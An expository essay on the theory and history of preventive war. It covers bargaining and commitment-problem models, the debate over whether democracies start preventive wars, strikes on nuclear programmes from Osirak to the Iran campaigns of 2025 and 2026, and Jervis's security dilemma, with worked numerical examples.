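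The bargaining model accounts less well for how destructive the war was expected to be, since even a poor peace is better than a sufficiently destructive war. Moltke predicted in 1905 that a war against France alone would leave the German people "utterly exhausted" even if they won, and in a memorandum of July 1914 he foresaw a war that would destroy European civilisation for decades. But the Bavarian legation reported on 31 July that the general staff expected to defeat France in four weeks. Germany was also partly responsible for its own expected decline, because it could have tried to keep up with its rivals. According to the historian Niall Ferguson, whose work Trachtenberg discusses, it was spending only 3.5 per cent of its national income on the military and could have afforded more, but its domestic politics and institutions prevented it from doing so.

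Russia's behaviour in 1914 is also puzzling, because a rising state does best to avoid a fight until its new strength is ready. Levy asks why Russia confronted Germany instead of buying time. Trachtenberg is astonished by how little attention governments gave to the terms of a possible settlement. Fearon would answer that governments don't propose promises that nobody can enforce. This explanation is hard to test, because the record would look much the same if the governments had simply not tried to reach a settlement.

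### Israel and Egypt in 1956

Egypt's arms purchase of 1955 threatened to shift the balance of power much faster than Russia's railways had. Israel had a short time to act before Egyptian crews learned to use their new tanks and aircraft.

Yet Israel did not attack until 29 October 1956. By then it had begun to receive the French arms that it had earlier failed to get, which reduced the danger from Egypt's Czech arms. But Egypt had nationalised the Suez Canal in July, and Britain and France were now ready to join an attack. Levy stresses that a state's chances in a preventive war depend on third countries as well as on the two rivals. Fear of the Czech arms helps to explain why Israel wanted a war, but its new allies were at least as important to the timing.

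### The dispute over democracies

Israel was a democracy, so the campaign bears on Randall Schweller's well-known claim, in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), that declining authoritarian leaders have preferred preventive war but no democracy has ever begun one. In his account, democracies accommodated the rising state, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength, depending on what kind of regime the rising state had. According to Silverstone, Schweller reasons that voters dislike making sacrifices for an unprovoked war and think it immoral to kill large numbers of people on a guess about the future, and that elected leaders have to respect both objections.

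Levy disagrees, and he and Joseph Gochal examined Israel's 1956 decision to go to war as a case of a democracy with a preventive motive. Silverstone, writing shortly before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, said it would be the first time a democracy actually fought a preventive war, so he evidently did not count Israel's Sinai campaign. Which cases count depends largely on how preventive war is defined. Schweller's claim concerned great powers. He required at least 1,000 battle deaths for a war, treated imperial conquest as a separate subject, and expected public opinion to restrain leaders from attacking strong opponents but not weak ones.

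| Attack by a democracy | The shift it feared | Why a narrow definition leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Israel on Egypt, 1956 | Egypt's new Czech arms | Israel was not a great power, and it had other motives |
| Israel on Iraq, 1981 | A future Iraqi nuclear weapon | A single raid is not a war |
| United States on Iraq, 2003 | Future Iraqi weapons of mass destruction | Iraq was far weaker than the United States |

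The case for Schweller's rule also depends on how democracy is defined. In 1914 almost every German man over 25 could vote for the national parliament, but the chancellor answered to the Kaiser. A scholar who judged regimes only by the right to vote would have to count Germany as a democracy, and its war in 1914 would then be a serious counterexample to the rule.

Each of these restrictions is defensible, but together they leave very few cases in which a democracy could have broken the rule. If authoritarian great powers attacked in one out of every five such situations, and equally warlike democracies had faced only five, there would still be about a one in three chance that all five ended peacefully. The absence of a democratic preventive war is therefore weak evidence for Schweller's explanation.

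Some direct evidence supports Levy's milder hypothesis, that democracies are more constrained. He cites later work by Silverstone on 1936, when German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland and Britain and France did not respond with force. Silverstone argues that British and French leaders feared that even a successful preventive war would seem illegitimate at home and leave an unstable peace. Levy thinks this needs further testing. The debate over Iraq suggests that the constraint depends on the threat. Silverstone found that moral objections came mostly from liberals, and that many other liberals in Congress voted for the war. Most supporters linked Iraq to future terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction, though they admitted that this threat was hard to prove and not immediate.

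### Power shifts that passed without war

Richard Ned Lebow concluded in *Windows of Opportunity* (1984) that states seldom attack when they have a temporary military advantage. German policy before 1914 supports this conclusion. In 1905 Russia was losing a war against Japan and could have done little to help France. Bethmann later called this Germany's best chance, but Germany did not attack. It went to war nine years later, when its odds were much worse.

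Mulligan (2014), in *Restraints on preventive war before 1914*, finds that the great powers considered preventive war several times between 1871 and 1913, not only in 1905, and rejected it each time. He examines four episodes, beginning with a Franco-German crisis in 1875. Between 1886 and 1888, German and Austrian staff officers wanted to attack France and Russia, and civilian and military leaders again refused. Bismarck said he opposed such wars because he could not "look into Providence's cards". Britain never attacked the growing German navy. Theodore Roosevelt had written in 1897 that he would destroy it at the first opportunity if he were an Englishman, and German leaders worried that Britain would repeat its 1807 attack on the Danish fleet at Copenhagen.

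A historian who studies only wars will miss the cases in which a state considered preventive war but did not fight. If 1914 is the only case counted, declining powers that consider preventive war always fight. Adding Mulligan's four episodes lowers the rate to one in five, which is probably still too high because his list contains only occasions on which somebody seriously proposed an attack. The opposite mistake is to treat every peaceful shift in power as evidence against the theory, since fear of an attack may have produced the deal.

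Statistical studies can include the peaceful cases, but they need a good measure of power. Levy recommends measuring military, economic and demographic strength separately instead of using a single index, as such studies often do. But even Bell and Johnson's estimates of expected shifts in power explain less than 1 per cent of the variation in conflict.

That figure is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because a power shift can make war much more likely and still barely help predict which rivals will fight. Suppose an ordinary pair of rivals has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going to war in any year, a large expected shift raises the chance to 3 in 1,000, and a tenth of all pairs face such a shift. The shift triples the risk of war but explains only about 0.03 per cent of the variation in which pairs go to war, because nearly all pairs stay at peace with or without a shift.

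Researchers also have to decide which wars to call preventive, but leaders may hide the motive before a war and exaggerate it afterwards, when fear of a rival is easier to excuse than ambition. Silverstone notes that Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler are among the rulers scholars most often cite for preventive wars, and that all three had other reasons to attack their neighbours. Even confidential advice from before a war can mislead, because officers may shape it to get the decision they want. In 1914, Castelnau told his government that the strategic situation would never be better, while privately thinking that the French army would be readier in a year.

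## Attacks on suspected weapons programmes

A government chooses whether to start a nuclear weapons programme, so a threat may persuade it not to, and it can keep its choice secret. Russia's growing strength was different, because Germany could not stop it without defeating Russia, and German officers could watch the Russian railways advance. Fearon's condition for preventive war assumes that the coming shift in power is given and known, so it does not account for deterrence or secrecy.

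### How secrecy leads to war

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro added both possibilities to the bargaining model in *Known Unknowns* (2014). One state, the target, decides whether to pay for a weapons programme that would shift power in its favour. A stronger state receives imperfect intelligence about that decision, then chooses whether to attack or make peace. The simplified example below follows their argument with invented numbers. A programme costs the target 1, even if it fails.

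| Outcome | Value to the stronger state | Value to the target, before the cost of any programme |
|---|---|---|
| Peace, with no programme | 8 | 2 |
| War before the target has the weapon | 6 | 1 |
| Peace after the target gets the weapon | 3 | 7 |

Suppose the stronger state can see any weapons programme. It would attack if it found one, because war is worth 6 to it and living with the weapon only 3. The target would get 1 from the war but would have spent 1 on the programme, leaving it with nothing, so it does better to build nothing and keep its 2. The threat of war prevents the programme without a war. If war were worth less than 3 to the stronger state, the target would build the weapon and the stronger state would accept it. Debs and Monteiro find that, in general, peace prevails when such investments are fully visible.

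Now suppose that intelligence detects only one programme in three but never raises a false alarm. If the stronger state attacked only on proof, the target would build, because building would be worth 4 to it on average, twice what it gets by holding back. But a stronger state that expected this would attack without proof, and the target would then do better not to build. Each side therefore has to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its own behaviour, the target builds half the time, and a stronger state that has found nothing still attacks two times out of three. Having found nothing, it puts the chance of a hidden programme at 40 per cent, which makes attacking and waiting equally attractive.

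| Outcome | Share of cases if war is worth 6 to the stronger state | Share if war is worth 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Target builds, and the stronger state finds out and attacks | 17% | 9% |
| Target builds, and the stronger state attacks on suspicion | 22% | 12% |
| Target builds in secret and gets the weapon | 11% | 6% |
| Target builds nothing, and the stronger state attacks by mistake | 33% | 48% |
| Target builds nothing, and peace continues | 17% | 24% |

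The second column illustrates a surprising result in *Known Unknowns*, that mistaken wars become more common when war brings smaller losses or is more effective. In the example, they rise from 46 to 70 per cent of all wars. A state that expects an easy victory attacks on weaker suspicion. Its target knows this and builds less often, so a larger share of the attacks falls on states that have no programme.

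Better intelligence removes the problem because, once the chance of discovery is above two in three, the target loses by building weapons even if the stronger state waits for proof. A target without a weapons programme would therefore like to prove it, but showing that one building is empty does not rule out a laboratory elsewhere. The target may also want its other enemies to remain unsure whether it has a programme.

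### The Soviet Union and China

General Leslie Groves, who had run the American atomic bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make such weapons. President Truman's government did not try this against the Soviet Union. It knew little about where the Soviet bomb plants were or how far the work had progressed. In July 1949 American intelligence thought the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949.

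The United States knew of too few targets to stop the Soviet bomb programme with a raid. It would have had to fight a general war, and in mid-1948 it had about 50 atomic bombs. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that attacks on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The committee did not expect this to force a surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. Any delay to the Soviet bomb would have lasted only as long as the United States could keep up the war or occupy the Soviet Union. In terms of the example, war was a worse option for the United States than living with the Soviet weapon, so the American monopoly did not deter Stalin from building a bomb.

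China's nuclear programme alarmed President Kennedy. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson trace the American debate over whether to stop it in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about limiting or preventing Chinese nuclear development, but Khrushchev was not interested. American satellites had photographed the test site at Lop Nur, but in August 1964 analysts still thought a test before the end of the year was unlikely. They also expected a plutonium bomb, but China tested a uranium bomb on 16 October, so an attack on its supposed plutonium plant would have missed the uranium for the bomb.

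State Department planners judged in 1964 that a small Chinese arsenal would change the military balance very little, and that an attack would delay the programme by a few years at best. China could have responded by attacking Taiwan or American forces and allies in Asia, and the United States could not count on Soviet neutrality. A month before China's first nuclear test, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let it happen than make an unprovoked attack alone. China and the United States have not fought a war since China got the bomb. This suggests that the planners were right but does not prove it, because nobody in 1964 could know how Mao Zedong would behave with nuclear weapons.

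### Osirak, 1981

Israel knew far more about the Iraqi reactor at Osirak than the United States had known about Soviet or Chinese sites. France had sold Iraq the reactor along with highly enriched fuel, and Israeli leaders feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium. Any attack had to come before the reactor started running, because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Supporters of the raid hoped it would delay Iraq's programme by several years. Iraq was in no position to retaliate because it had been fighting Iran since September 1980. Iranian aircraft had already bombed the site that month, with little effect. Israeli ministers worried about the diplomatic consequences, above all the danger to their new peace with Egypt. The chiefs of Mossad and military intelligence opposed the attack.

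The raid destroyed the reactor, and Iraq never replaced it. Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. Admirers of the raid consider this the decisive fact, because a nuclear-armed Iraq would have been much harder to drive out of Kuwait.

Critics reply that the raid created the danger it was meant to remove. Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* cites two of them, the political scientists Dan Reiter and Richard Betts (*The Osirak Fallacy*, 2006). They argue that the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that French technicians and international inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt. After the raid Saddam Hussein turned to enriching uranium in secret. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, recalled that the programme grew from 400 specialists to 7,000. Hamza is a doubtful witness, because other Iraqi scientists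 accused him of exaggerating his own role, but the scale of the concealment is well established. The American-led coalition began its air war in January 1991 with two nuclear sites on its target list, and inspectors later found about twenty.

Both sides accept that the raid closed off the plutonium route, but they disagree about whether Iraq would have started the secret programme without it. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer studied Iraqi sources for *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) and concluded that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb without firmly deciding to build one, and that the raid prompted that decision. This is the best evidence available on what Iraqi leaders intended, and it favours the critics. But even without a firm decision, a programme with a reactor could quickly have become a weapons programme once Saddam was at war with Iran. The raid probably delayed one route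 by some years but prompted a larger effort on another, which foreign intelligence could barely see. That effort ended only with the Gulf War of 1991 and the intrusive inspections that followed.

### Iraq, 2003

By 2002 Iraq had kept inspectors out for nearly four years. That October, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade, or within a year if it bought the fissile material abroad. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. American commanders feared that Iraq would use chemical or biological weapons against the invading troops, and issued them protective suits. The CIA thought Saddam much more likely to use such weapons if he was sure that an attack was coming. But the United States expected to win quickly, and it sought to end the programme permanently by removing the government.

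The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Saddam had ended his nuclear programme in 1991. It also found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Nearly 4,500 American troops had died by the time the United States withdrew in 2011, and the Iraq Body Count project had counted more than 100,000 Iraqi civilian deaths.

*Known Unknowns* uses the 2003 Iraq War as its main illustration. Iraq had stopped building weapons of mass destruction but could not prove it, and the Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam had wanted Iran to believe he might still have them. The United States was much stronger than Iraq and expected an easy victory, and the paper's model predicts mistaken wars under these conditions.

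The last months before the war fit the model less well. Inspectors returned in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. A government trying to resolve its uncertainty would have given this finding great weight, or at least given the inspectors more time, but the United States invaded two weeks later. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, so uncertainty about weapons may have made the war easier to justify without being the only reason for it.

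### Iran, June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and nine days later the United States joined in, striking the nuclear complexes at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Before the attacks, American intelligence agencies judged that Iran could probably produce enough bomb-grade uranium and build a weapon in three to six months. Afterwards they raised the estimate to between nine months and a year, according to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a Reuters story of May 2026. By these estimates, the attacks delayed a possible weapon by three to nine months.

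These estimates start from a decision by Iran to build a bomb, so they do not predict when it will have one. Iran denies wanting nuclear weapons, and the IAEA and American agencies believe that it stopped developing a warhead in 2003, though Israel contends that it secretly kept important parts of that work. Foreign governments knew a great deal about Iran's capabilities but much less about its intentions.

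President Trump's objective in June 2025 was to degrade Iran's three largest nuclear facilities, according to The Spectator Australia's *The US and Israel launch a major attack on Iran* (2026). Removing the Iranian government was not a declared American aim. Israel's stated targets were the nuclear and missile programmes, though its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that the government might fall as a result. The United States feared attacks on its bases in the region. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and the fighting ended after twelve days.

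The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating. They also ended the inspections. According to the Miami Herald, the IAEA can no longer confirm where Iran keeps about 440 kilograms of 60 per cent enriched uranium, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. On 12 June Iran had told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency admitted that it still did not know the plant's exact location or "whether it contains nuclear material", according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

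### Iran from 28 February 2026

The second campaign began on 28 February 2026, after American and Iranian negotiators failed to agree on limits to Iran's nuclear programme. Trump promised that Iran would not obtain a nuclear weapon, and DW also lists its ballistic missiles and navy among his targets. Michigan Public's *Trump announces 'major combat operations' in Iran* (2026) quotes him as saying that the objective was to eliminate "imminent threats". But the attack was preventive in that his own intelligence agencies estimated that Iran was most of a year from a bomb, even if it had decided to build one.

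This time the declared aims extended to the Iranian government. According to FDD (2026), an American research institute, Netanyahu named two joint objectives: removing an "existential threat" and creating "the conditions" for regime change by the Iranian people. Accounts of Trump's position differ. Tandon (2026), in *In Iran attack, Trump seeks what he foreswore*, took his video address to mean that the campaign was meant to topple the clerical state. The Center for Israel Education (2026) notes that Trump urged Iranians to rise up without naming regime change as an American goal. According to Geo News' *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (2026), he went further on 6 March, saying that the war would end only with Iran's unconditional surrender and a new, "acceptable" leader.

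The opening strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Mojtaba Khamenei succeeded him, and the Islamic Republic survived. RUSI's *US and Israeli Strikes on Iran* (2026) had interpreted the plan as a bet that the state was weak enough for air power alone to end its nuclear and missile threat and break its ability to repress its population.

The Gulf monarchies had lobbied for a diplomatic settlement because they feared a long regional war. Iran retaliated faster and on a larger scale than in June 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *US, Israel Launch Attacks on Iran as Trump Urges Uprising* attributes this to Tehran seeing the conflict as a threat to its existence. Iran launched missiles at Israel and at American bases across the region. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's oil and gas normally passes, so it could still cause a global energy crisis while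 losing its navy and most of its air defences.

The campaign did far more damage to Iran's ordinary forces than to its nuclear programme. In May the head of American forces in the region told Congress that they had destroyed 161 Iranian naval ships and 82 per cent of Iran's air defence systems. That same month, American agencies still estimated that Iran would need up to a year to build a bomb, the same estimate as after the previous summer's strikes. American aircraft had mostly attacked other targets, and few large nuclear facilities were left to bomb. Eric Brewer, who once led American intelligence assessments of the programme, said that the uranium was probably too deep underground for American weapons to reach. Officials had considered sending troops to seize it from the tunnels at Isfahan. The estimate does leave out a real gain from the campaign. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio,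 argued that without its air defences Iran would find it harder to protect a rushed attempt to build a bomb.

Iran and the United States agreed a truce in April and signed a memorandum in June, but never completely stopped fighting. American analysts concluded in July that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). In November Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, but said it was committed to resuming inspections once conditions allowed, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026). In early December talks were stalled and the United States was enforcing a naval blockade. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) quotes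 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, as saying the Americans had "bombed the negotiating table".

### Which programmes states attack

These six cases are among the best known. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks by foreign states since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Many of these attacks, such as the Allied raids on German heavy-water production in Norway, took place during wars that had begun for other reasons.

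Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which one country struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They expected three things to make this more likely: a history of violent conflict between the two countries, a highly autocratic government in the country with the programme, and sharply different foreign policies. Past violent conflict has a coefficient of 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. If this is read as a change in log odds, such a history multiplies the odds by about 17. The estimate is very imprecise, as expected with so few cases, and the true figure could plausibly be from about 2 to more than 100. Fox and colleagues reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same result, which rules out a calculation error but does not test whether the finding holds under different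 assumptions.

Fuhrmann and Kreps find no evidence that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. States accept serious consequences if they believe that a country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively once it has them. The 2026 war fits this finding, since the United States and Israel attacked Iran even though it could retaliate by closing the Strait of Hormuz.

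The American decisions of the 1940s and 1960s seem to contradict the study, since concern about retaliation featured heavily in both. This may be partly because the study covers attacks that governments seriously considered as well as those they carried out. The United States had fought China in Korea and saw it as an aggressive dictatorship. As the study would predict, it seriously considered an attack, but it decided against one. The factors that lead a government to consider an attack may differ from those that determine whether it goes ahead.

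### What an attack delays

How long an attack delays a programme depends on what the programme needs most. Iraq in 1981 relied on one large reactor that it could not build itself, and France did not replace the reactor after Israel destroyed it. Syria similarly depended on a reactor that it was building in secret with North Korean help. Israeli aircraft destroyed that reactor in September 2007, and Syria did not rebuild it. Israel avoided retaliation partly by saying nothing in public.

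Uranium enrichment is harder to stop. Centrifuges fit into ordinary halls or tunnels, and a country that makes its own can replace them. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is thought to have wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing. By 2025 Iran held uranium enriched most of the way to bomb grade. As long as that material survives, bombing the enrichment plants can block only the last and shortest stage of enrichment. Killing scientists may have more effect than official estimates suggest. The former inspector David Albright told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed", and he thinks the assassinations have made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work.

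An attacker may also lose information about the programme it attacks. Inspectors could measure Iran's uranium before June 2025 but now cannot find it. Similarly, in Iraq after 1981, a programme that inspectors did not know about replaced the one they could visit. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a lower chance of discovery makes secret building more attractive and attacks on suspicion more likely. By September 2026 Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike another Iranian site, Pickaxe Mountain, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

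The simplified example above assumed that an attack always ends the programme. Suppose instead that the programme sometimes survives, and that a target which gets the weapon after a war enjoys 6 instead of 7. If restraint would keep the target safe, it will build in full view of its enemy whenever the programme has more than a 40 per cent chance of surviving an attack. If the target expects an attack whatever it does, perhaps because the attacker wants to remove its government, that threshold falls to 20 per cent. A threat of force therefore prevents a programme most reliably when the attacker could destroy it and would leave a compliant government alone. Iran's uranium is out of reach of American bombs, and its leaders have heard their enemies call for their overthrow, so neither condition holds there. Iran has nevertheless not openly decided to build a bomb, though in November 2026 it raised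 the prospect of enriching uranium to 90 per cent, according to Stephen, in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb while inspectors are kept out?*

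## The security dilemma and the advantage of striking first

Like Iran's enrichment plants, most weapons leave a government's intentions in doubt, because a government that fears an attack often buys the same things as one that plans an attack. This can produce a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) explains when the dilemma is severe and when states can escape it.

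A householder can bar the windows without threatening the neighbors, but states seldom have such harmless ways to protect themselves. Britain before 1914 needed a navy strong enough to protect its imports, but any such navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German navy would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis considers Grey partly right, because Germany did intend its fleet for use against Britain, but says the British often overlooked how easily they could seize German colonies and shipping in any quarrel.

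In 1903 a British officer, W. G. Nicholson, compared the likely results of building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He thought a British line would bring "a considerable defensive advantage" and a Russian line would give Russia an offensive one. If both countries built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted its money, but he considered this much better than letting Russia build alone, so he favoured building. He did not mention the possibility that neither country would build.

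In Jervis's view, the security dilemma depends most on how much a state would lose if it held back and its rival did not. A country that can survive a surprise attack can wait for better evidence of its rival's intentions. American officials disagreed about how much they stood to lose when they debated a crash programme to develop the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

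### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two things. The first is whether attack is easier than defence, meaning that a state can destroy its enemy's army and take its territory more easily than it can protect its own. Suppose one state spends 100 on new forces. If defence is easier, its rival might restore its own safety by spending 50, and the first state might then need only 25 to answer that. An arms race on these terms soon dies out, after the first state has spent about 133 in total and its rival about 67. If attack is easier, the rival might have to spend 120 and the first state 144 in reply, so the race has no natural end.

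The ease of attack also affects how states use their existing forces in a crisis. In 1914 both sides believed that the army that moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation. The navies felt no such pressure, because mines, submarines and coastal guns protected a fleet in harbour, and each navy began the war by preparing to defend itself. Trenches and machine guns turned out to favour the defender overwhelmingly on land, but governments act on what they believe about weapons. Mistaken beliefs can also make attack less tempting. Jervis thinks the 1950s would have been more dangerous if American and Soviet leaders had realised how much they could gain by striking first while nuclear forces were vulnerable.

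The other condition is whether offensive weapons can be distinguished from defensive ones. A fortress, for example, can keep an army out but cannot be used to invade. If purely defensive weapons are available and effective, a peaceful state can make itself safe without alarming its neighbours, an aggressor has to reveal itself by buying offensive ones, and governments can agree to ban the weapons most useful for attacking.

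The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga doubted that offensive weapons could be distinguished from defensive ones, since a weapon's character depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without its anti-aircraft missiles, which seemed purely defensive. Fortifications can also help an aggressor. In 1936 the German foreign minister said that new fortifications in the west would change the foreign policies of central European countries, because France would no longer be able to enter Germany to help them. Jervis accepts that few weapons serve only one purpose, but thinks it is often possible to judge which purpose a weapon serves better.

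### The four combinations

Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meaning of "offensive" and "defensive". Neither side can protect its cities, so each relies on its second-strike capability. A weapon that threatens the other side's ability to retaliate is offensive, even if it is a missile shield. Jervis gives a nuclear example for each combination of his two conditions.

| Which is easier? | Do offensive and defensive forces look different? | Nuclear example | Likely result |
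|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | No | Vulnerable land-based missiles that carry several warheads each | Peaceful states behave like aggressors, and a crisis creates strong pressure to strike first |
| Defence | No | Well-protected land-based missiles with one warhead each | States alarm one another, but can afford to respond slowly |
| Attack | Yes | Missile submarines that an enemy can easily find and sink | A state can show restraint by not building submarine-hunting forces, but aggression may succeed |
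| Defence | Yes | Missile submarines that an enemy cannot find | Each state can be safe without threatening the others |

European leaders before 1914 believed they were in something close to the first situation. Jervis argues that they would have been in the fourth if they had understood the weapons they had. Most of history resembles the second, because defence was usually easier but the armies and mobile guns that supported a fortress could also support an invasion. Jervis thinks the third is unlikely between nuclear powers.

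Putting more warheads on each missile increases the advantage of striking first. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos and two warheads are enough to destroy a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires everything destroys only 50 silos and has no missiles left. If each missile carries ten, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, notes that the same warheads are much less dangerous on submarines, which offer an enemy no target, although a large number of warheads there may still make a rival fear an overwhelming first strike.

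Chyba finds similar ambiguities in newer technologies. American missile defences might help deter North Korea, but to China they might look like a means of stopping the few missiles that survived an American first strike. A government that discovers intruders in its military computers may be unable to tell whether they are spying or preparing an attack. Rivals can watch missile defence tests but may see nothing of a new cyber weapon or a government's advances in AI, and that uncertainty encourages them to assume the worst.

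### Fear of a rival's motives

A security dilemma can lead to hostility between two states that each want only safety. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis 2001) suggests testing for one by asking whether much of the conflict would have been avoided if each side could have read the other's archives. A preventive motive can remain even when each side has that knowledge, since the declining state in Fearon's model attacks even though it knows exactly what its rival wants.

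In practice the two problems overlap. Jervis's 2001 account of the security dilemma includes the fear that a peaceful rival will become aggressive later, and archives cannot show whether it would have. He also describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety, but a rival's growing power or a new technology makes safety unattainable. This is close to a commitment problem, and better understanding would not solve it.

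Fearon objects that the security dilemma alone does not explain why anyone fights. Suppose one state arms and its neighbour attacks out of fear. If the first state foresaw the attack, it had good reason to offer a deal to prevent it. If it did not, it miscalculated, and we still need to explain why the two governments could not clear up the mistake by talking.

Talking may not reveal a state's motives, because a government planning a conquest would also insist that its weapons were for defence. Glaser (2024) explains in *Fear Factor* that this matters for policy because the standard advice is to deter a greedy state with greater military strength, which an insecure state may see as a threat.

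Doubt can lead two peaceful governments to war. Suppose a government that wants only safety values peace at 10, a surprise attack on its rival at 8, a war in which both sides attack at once at 4, and waiting while the rival attacks at zero. It will attack if it thinks the chance of an attack by its rival is above one in three. Suppose it also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival is bent on conquest. That alone is not enough to make it attack, but a peaceful rival might also attack out of fear. If the government thinks the chance that a peaceful rival would do so is above one in six, the total chance of an attack passes one in three, and the government attacks.

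New weapons can have the same effect. Suppose an aggressor would certainly buy tanks and a peaceful state would buy them 40 per cent of the time. If the rival buys tanks, the government should raise its estimate of the chance that the rival is an aggressor from 20 to 38 per cent, which is enough to justify an attack even if peaceful rivals never attack out of fear. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) analyses how conflict can grow from uncertainty about what an adversary wants, has done and believes. In its models, this uncertainty can produce spirals and cycles of conflict as well as a single war.

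Uncertainty about motives therefore supplies much of the explanation that Fearon finds missing, especially when offensive and defensive weapons are hard to tell apart. If the peaceful rival could protect itself with fortifications, it could reassure the government by buying those instead of tanks. Fearon agrees that hidden motives matter, but he treats them as a case of private information, one of his own explanations for war. The disagreement is partly about whether the security dilemma should count as a separate cause.

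### When no deal survives a first-strike advantage

An advantage in striking first can create a commitment problem even between governments that have no doubts about each other's motives. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. The prospect of retaliation does not make the promise credible, because the victim may not be alive to retaliate.

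As before, the whole prize is worth 1 and war costs the two states cA and cB. Let A's chance of winning be pf if it attacks first and ps if B does. A will keep to a deal only if its share is at least pf − cA, which is what it could expect from a surprise attack. B could expect 1 − ps − cB from attacking first, so it will leave A no more than ps + cB. A share that satisfies both exists only if

pf − ps ≤ cA + cB.

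The left side is how much moving first raises a state's chance of winning, which is the same for both states. If this gain exceeds their combined costs of war, no deal will hold. In the two cases below, war costs each state 0.1.

| A's chance of winning if A attacks first | A's chance if B attacks first | Value to A of attacking first | Value to B of attacking first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
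| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.45 | A deal holds if A gets between 0.5 and 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | No deal holds |

In the second case, both states would hold back only if their shares added up to 1.1, but there is only 1 to divide. Both would still prefer peace to a war in which they attacked at the same time. If A had a 0.55 chance of winning such a war, it could expect 0.45 and B 0.35, so both would prefer an even split. But A would break that agreement because a surprise attack is worth 0.6 to it. The problem resembles preventive war because, as Powell points out, a state that chooses to bargain gives its rival the chance to strike first.

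Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often been large enough to rule out every deal. Even in 1914, leaders did not argue that one side would want to attack no matter what settlement they reached. They had lived at peace with the same weapons before July. They worried about the advantage of moving first only late in the crisis, when they also saw political disadvantages in appearing to be the aggressor.

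He thinks it more plausible that a first-strike advantage makes other causes of war more dangerous. In the first case above, the range of workable deals is only 0.05 wide, compared with 0.2 if neither side gained by moving first. If A believed that war would cost B 0.1 when the true figure was 0.04, A might demand a share that B would fight to avoid. At B's true cost, no workable deal would remain, whereas without the first-strike advantage the range would still be 0.14 wide.

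Fearon also argues that easier attack does not always make war more likely. If attacking merely takes fewer resources than defending, there are fewer deals that both sides would accept, but this commitment problem does not arise. States that care mainly about survival may even become more cautious if a new weapon makes both total victory and total defeat more likely.

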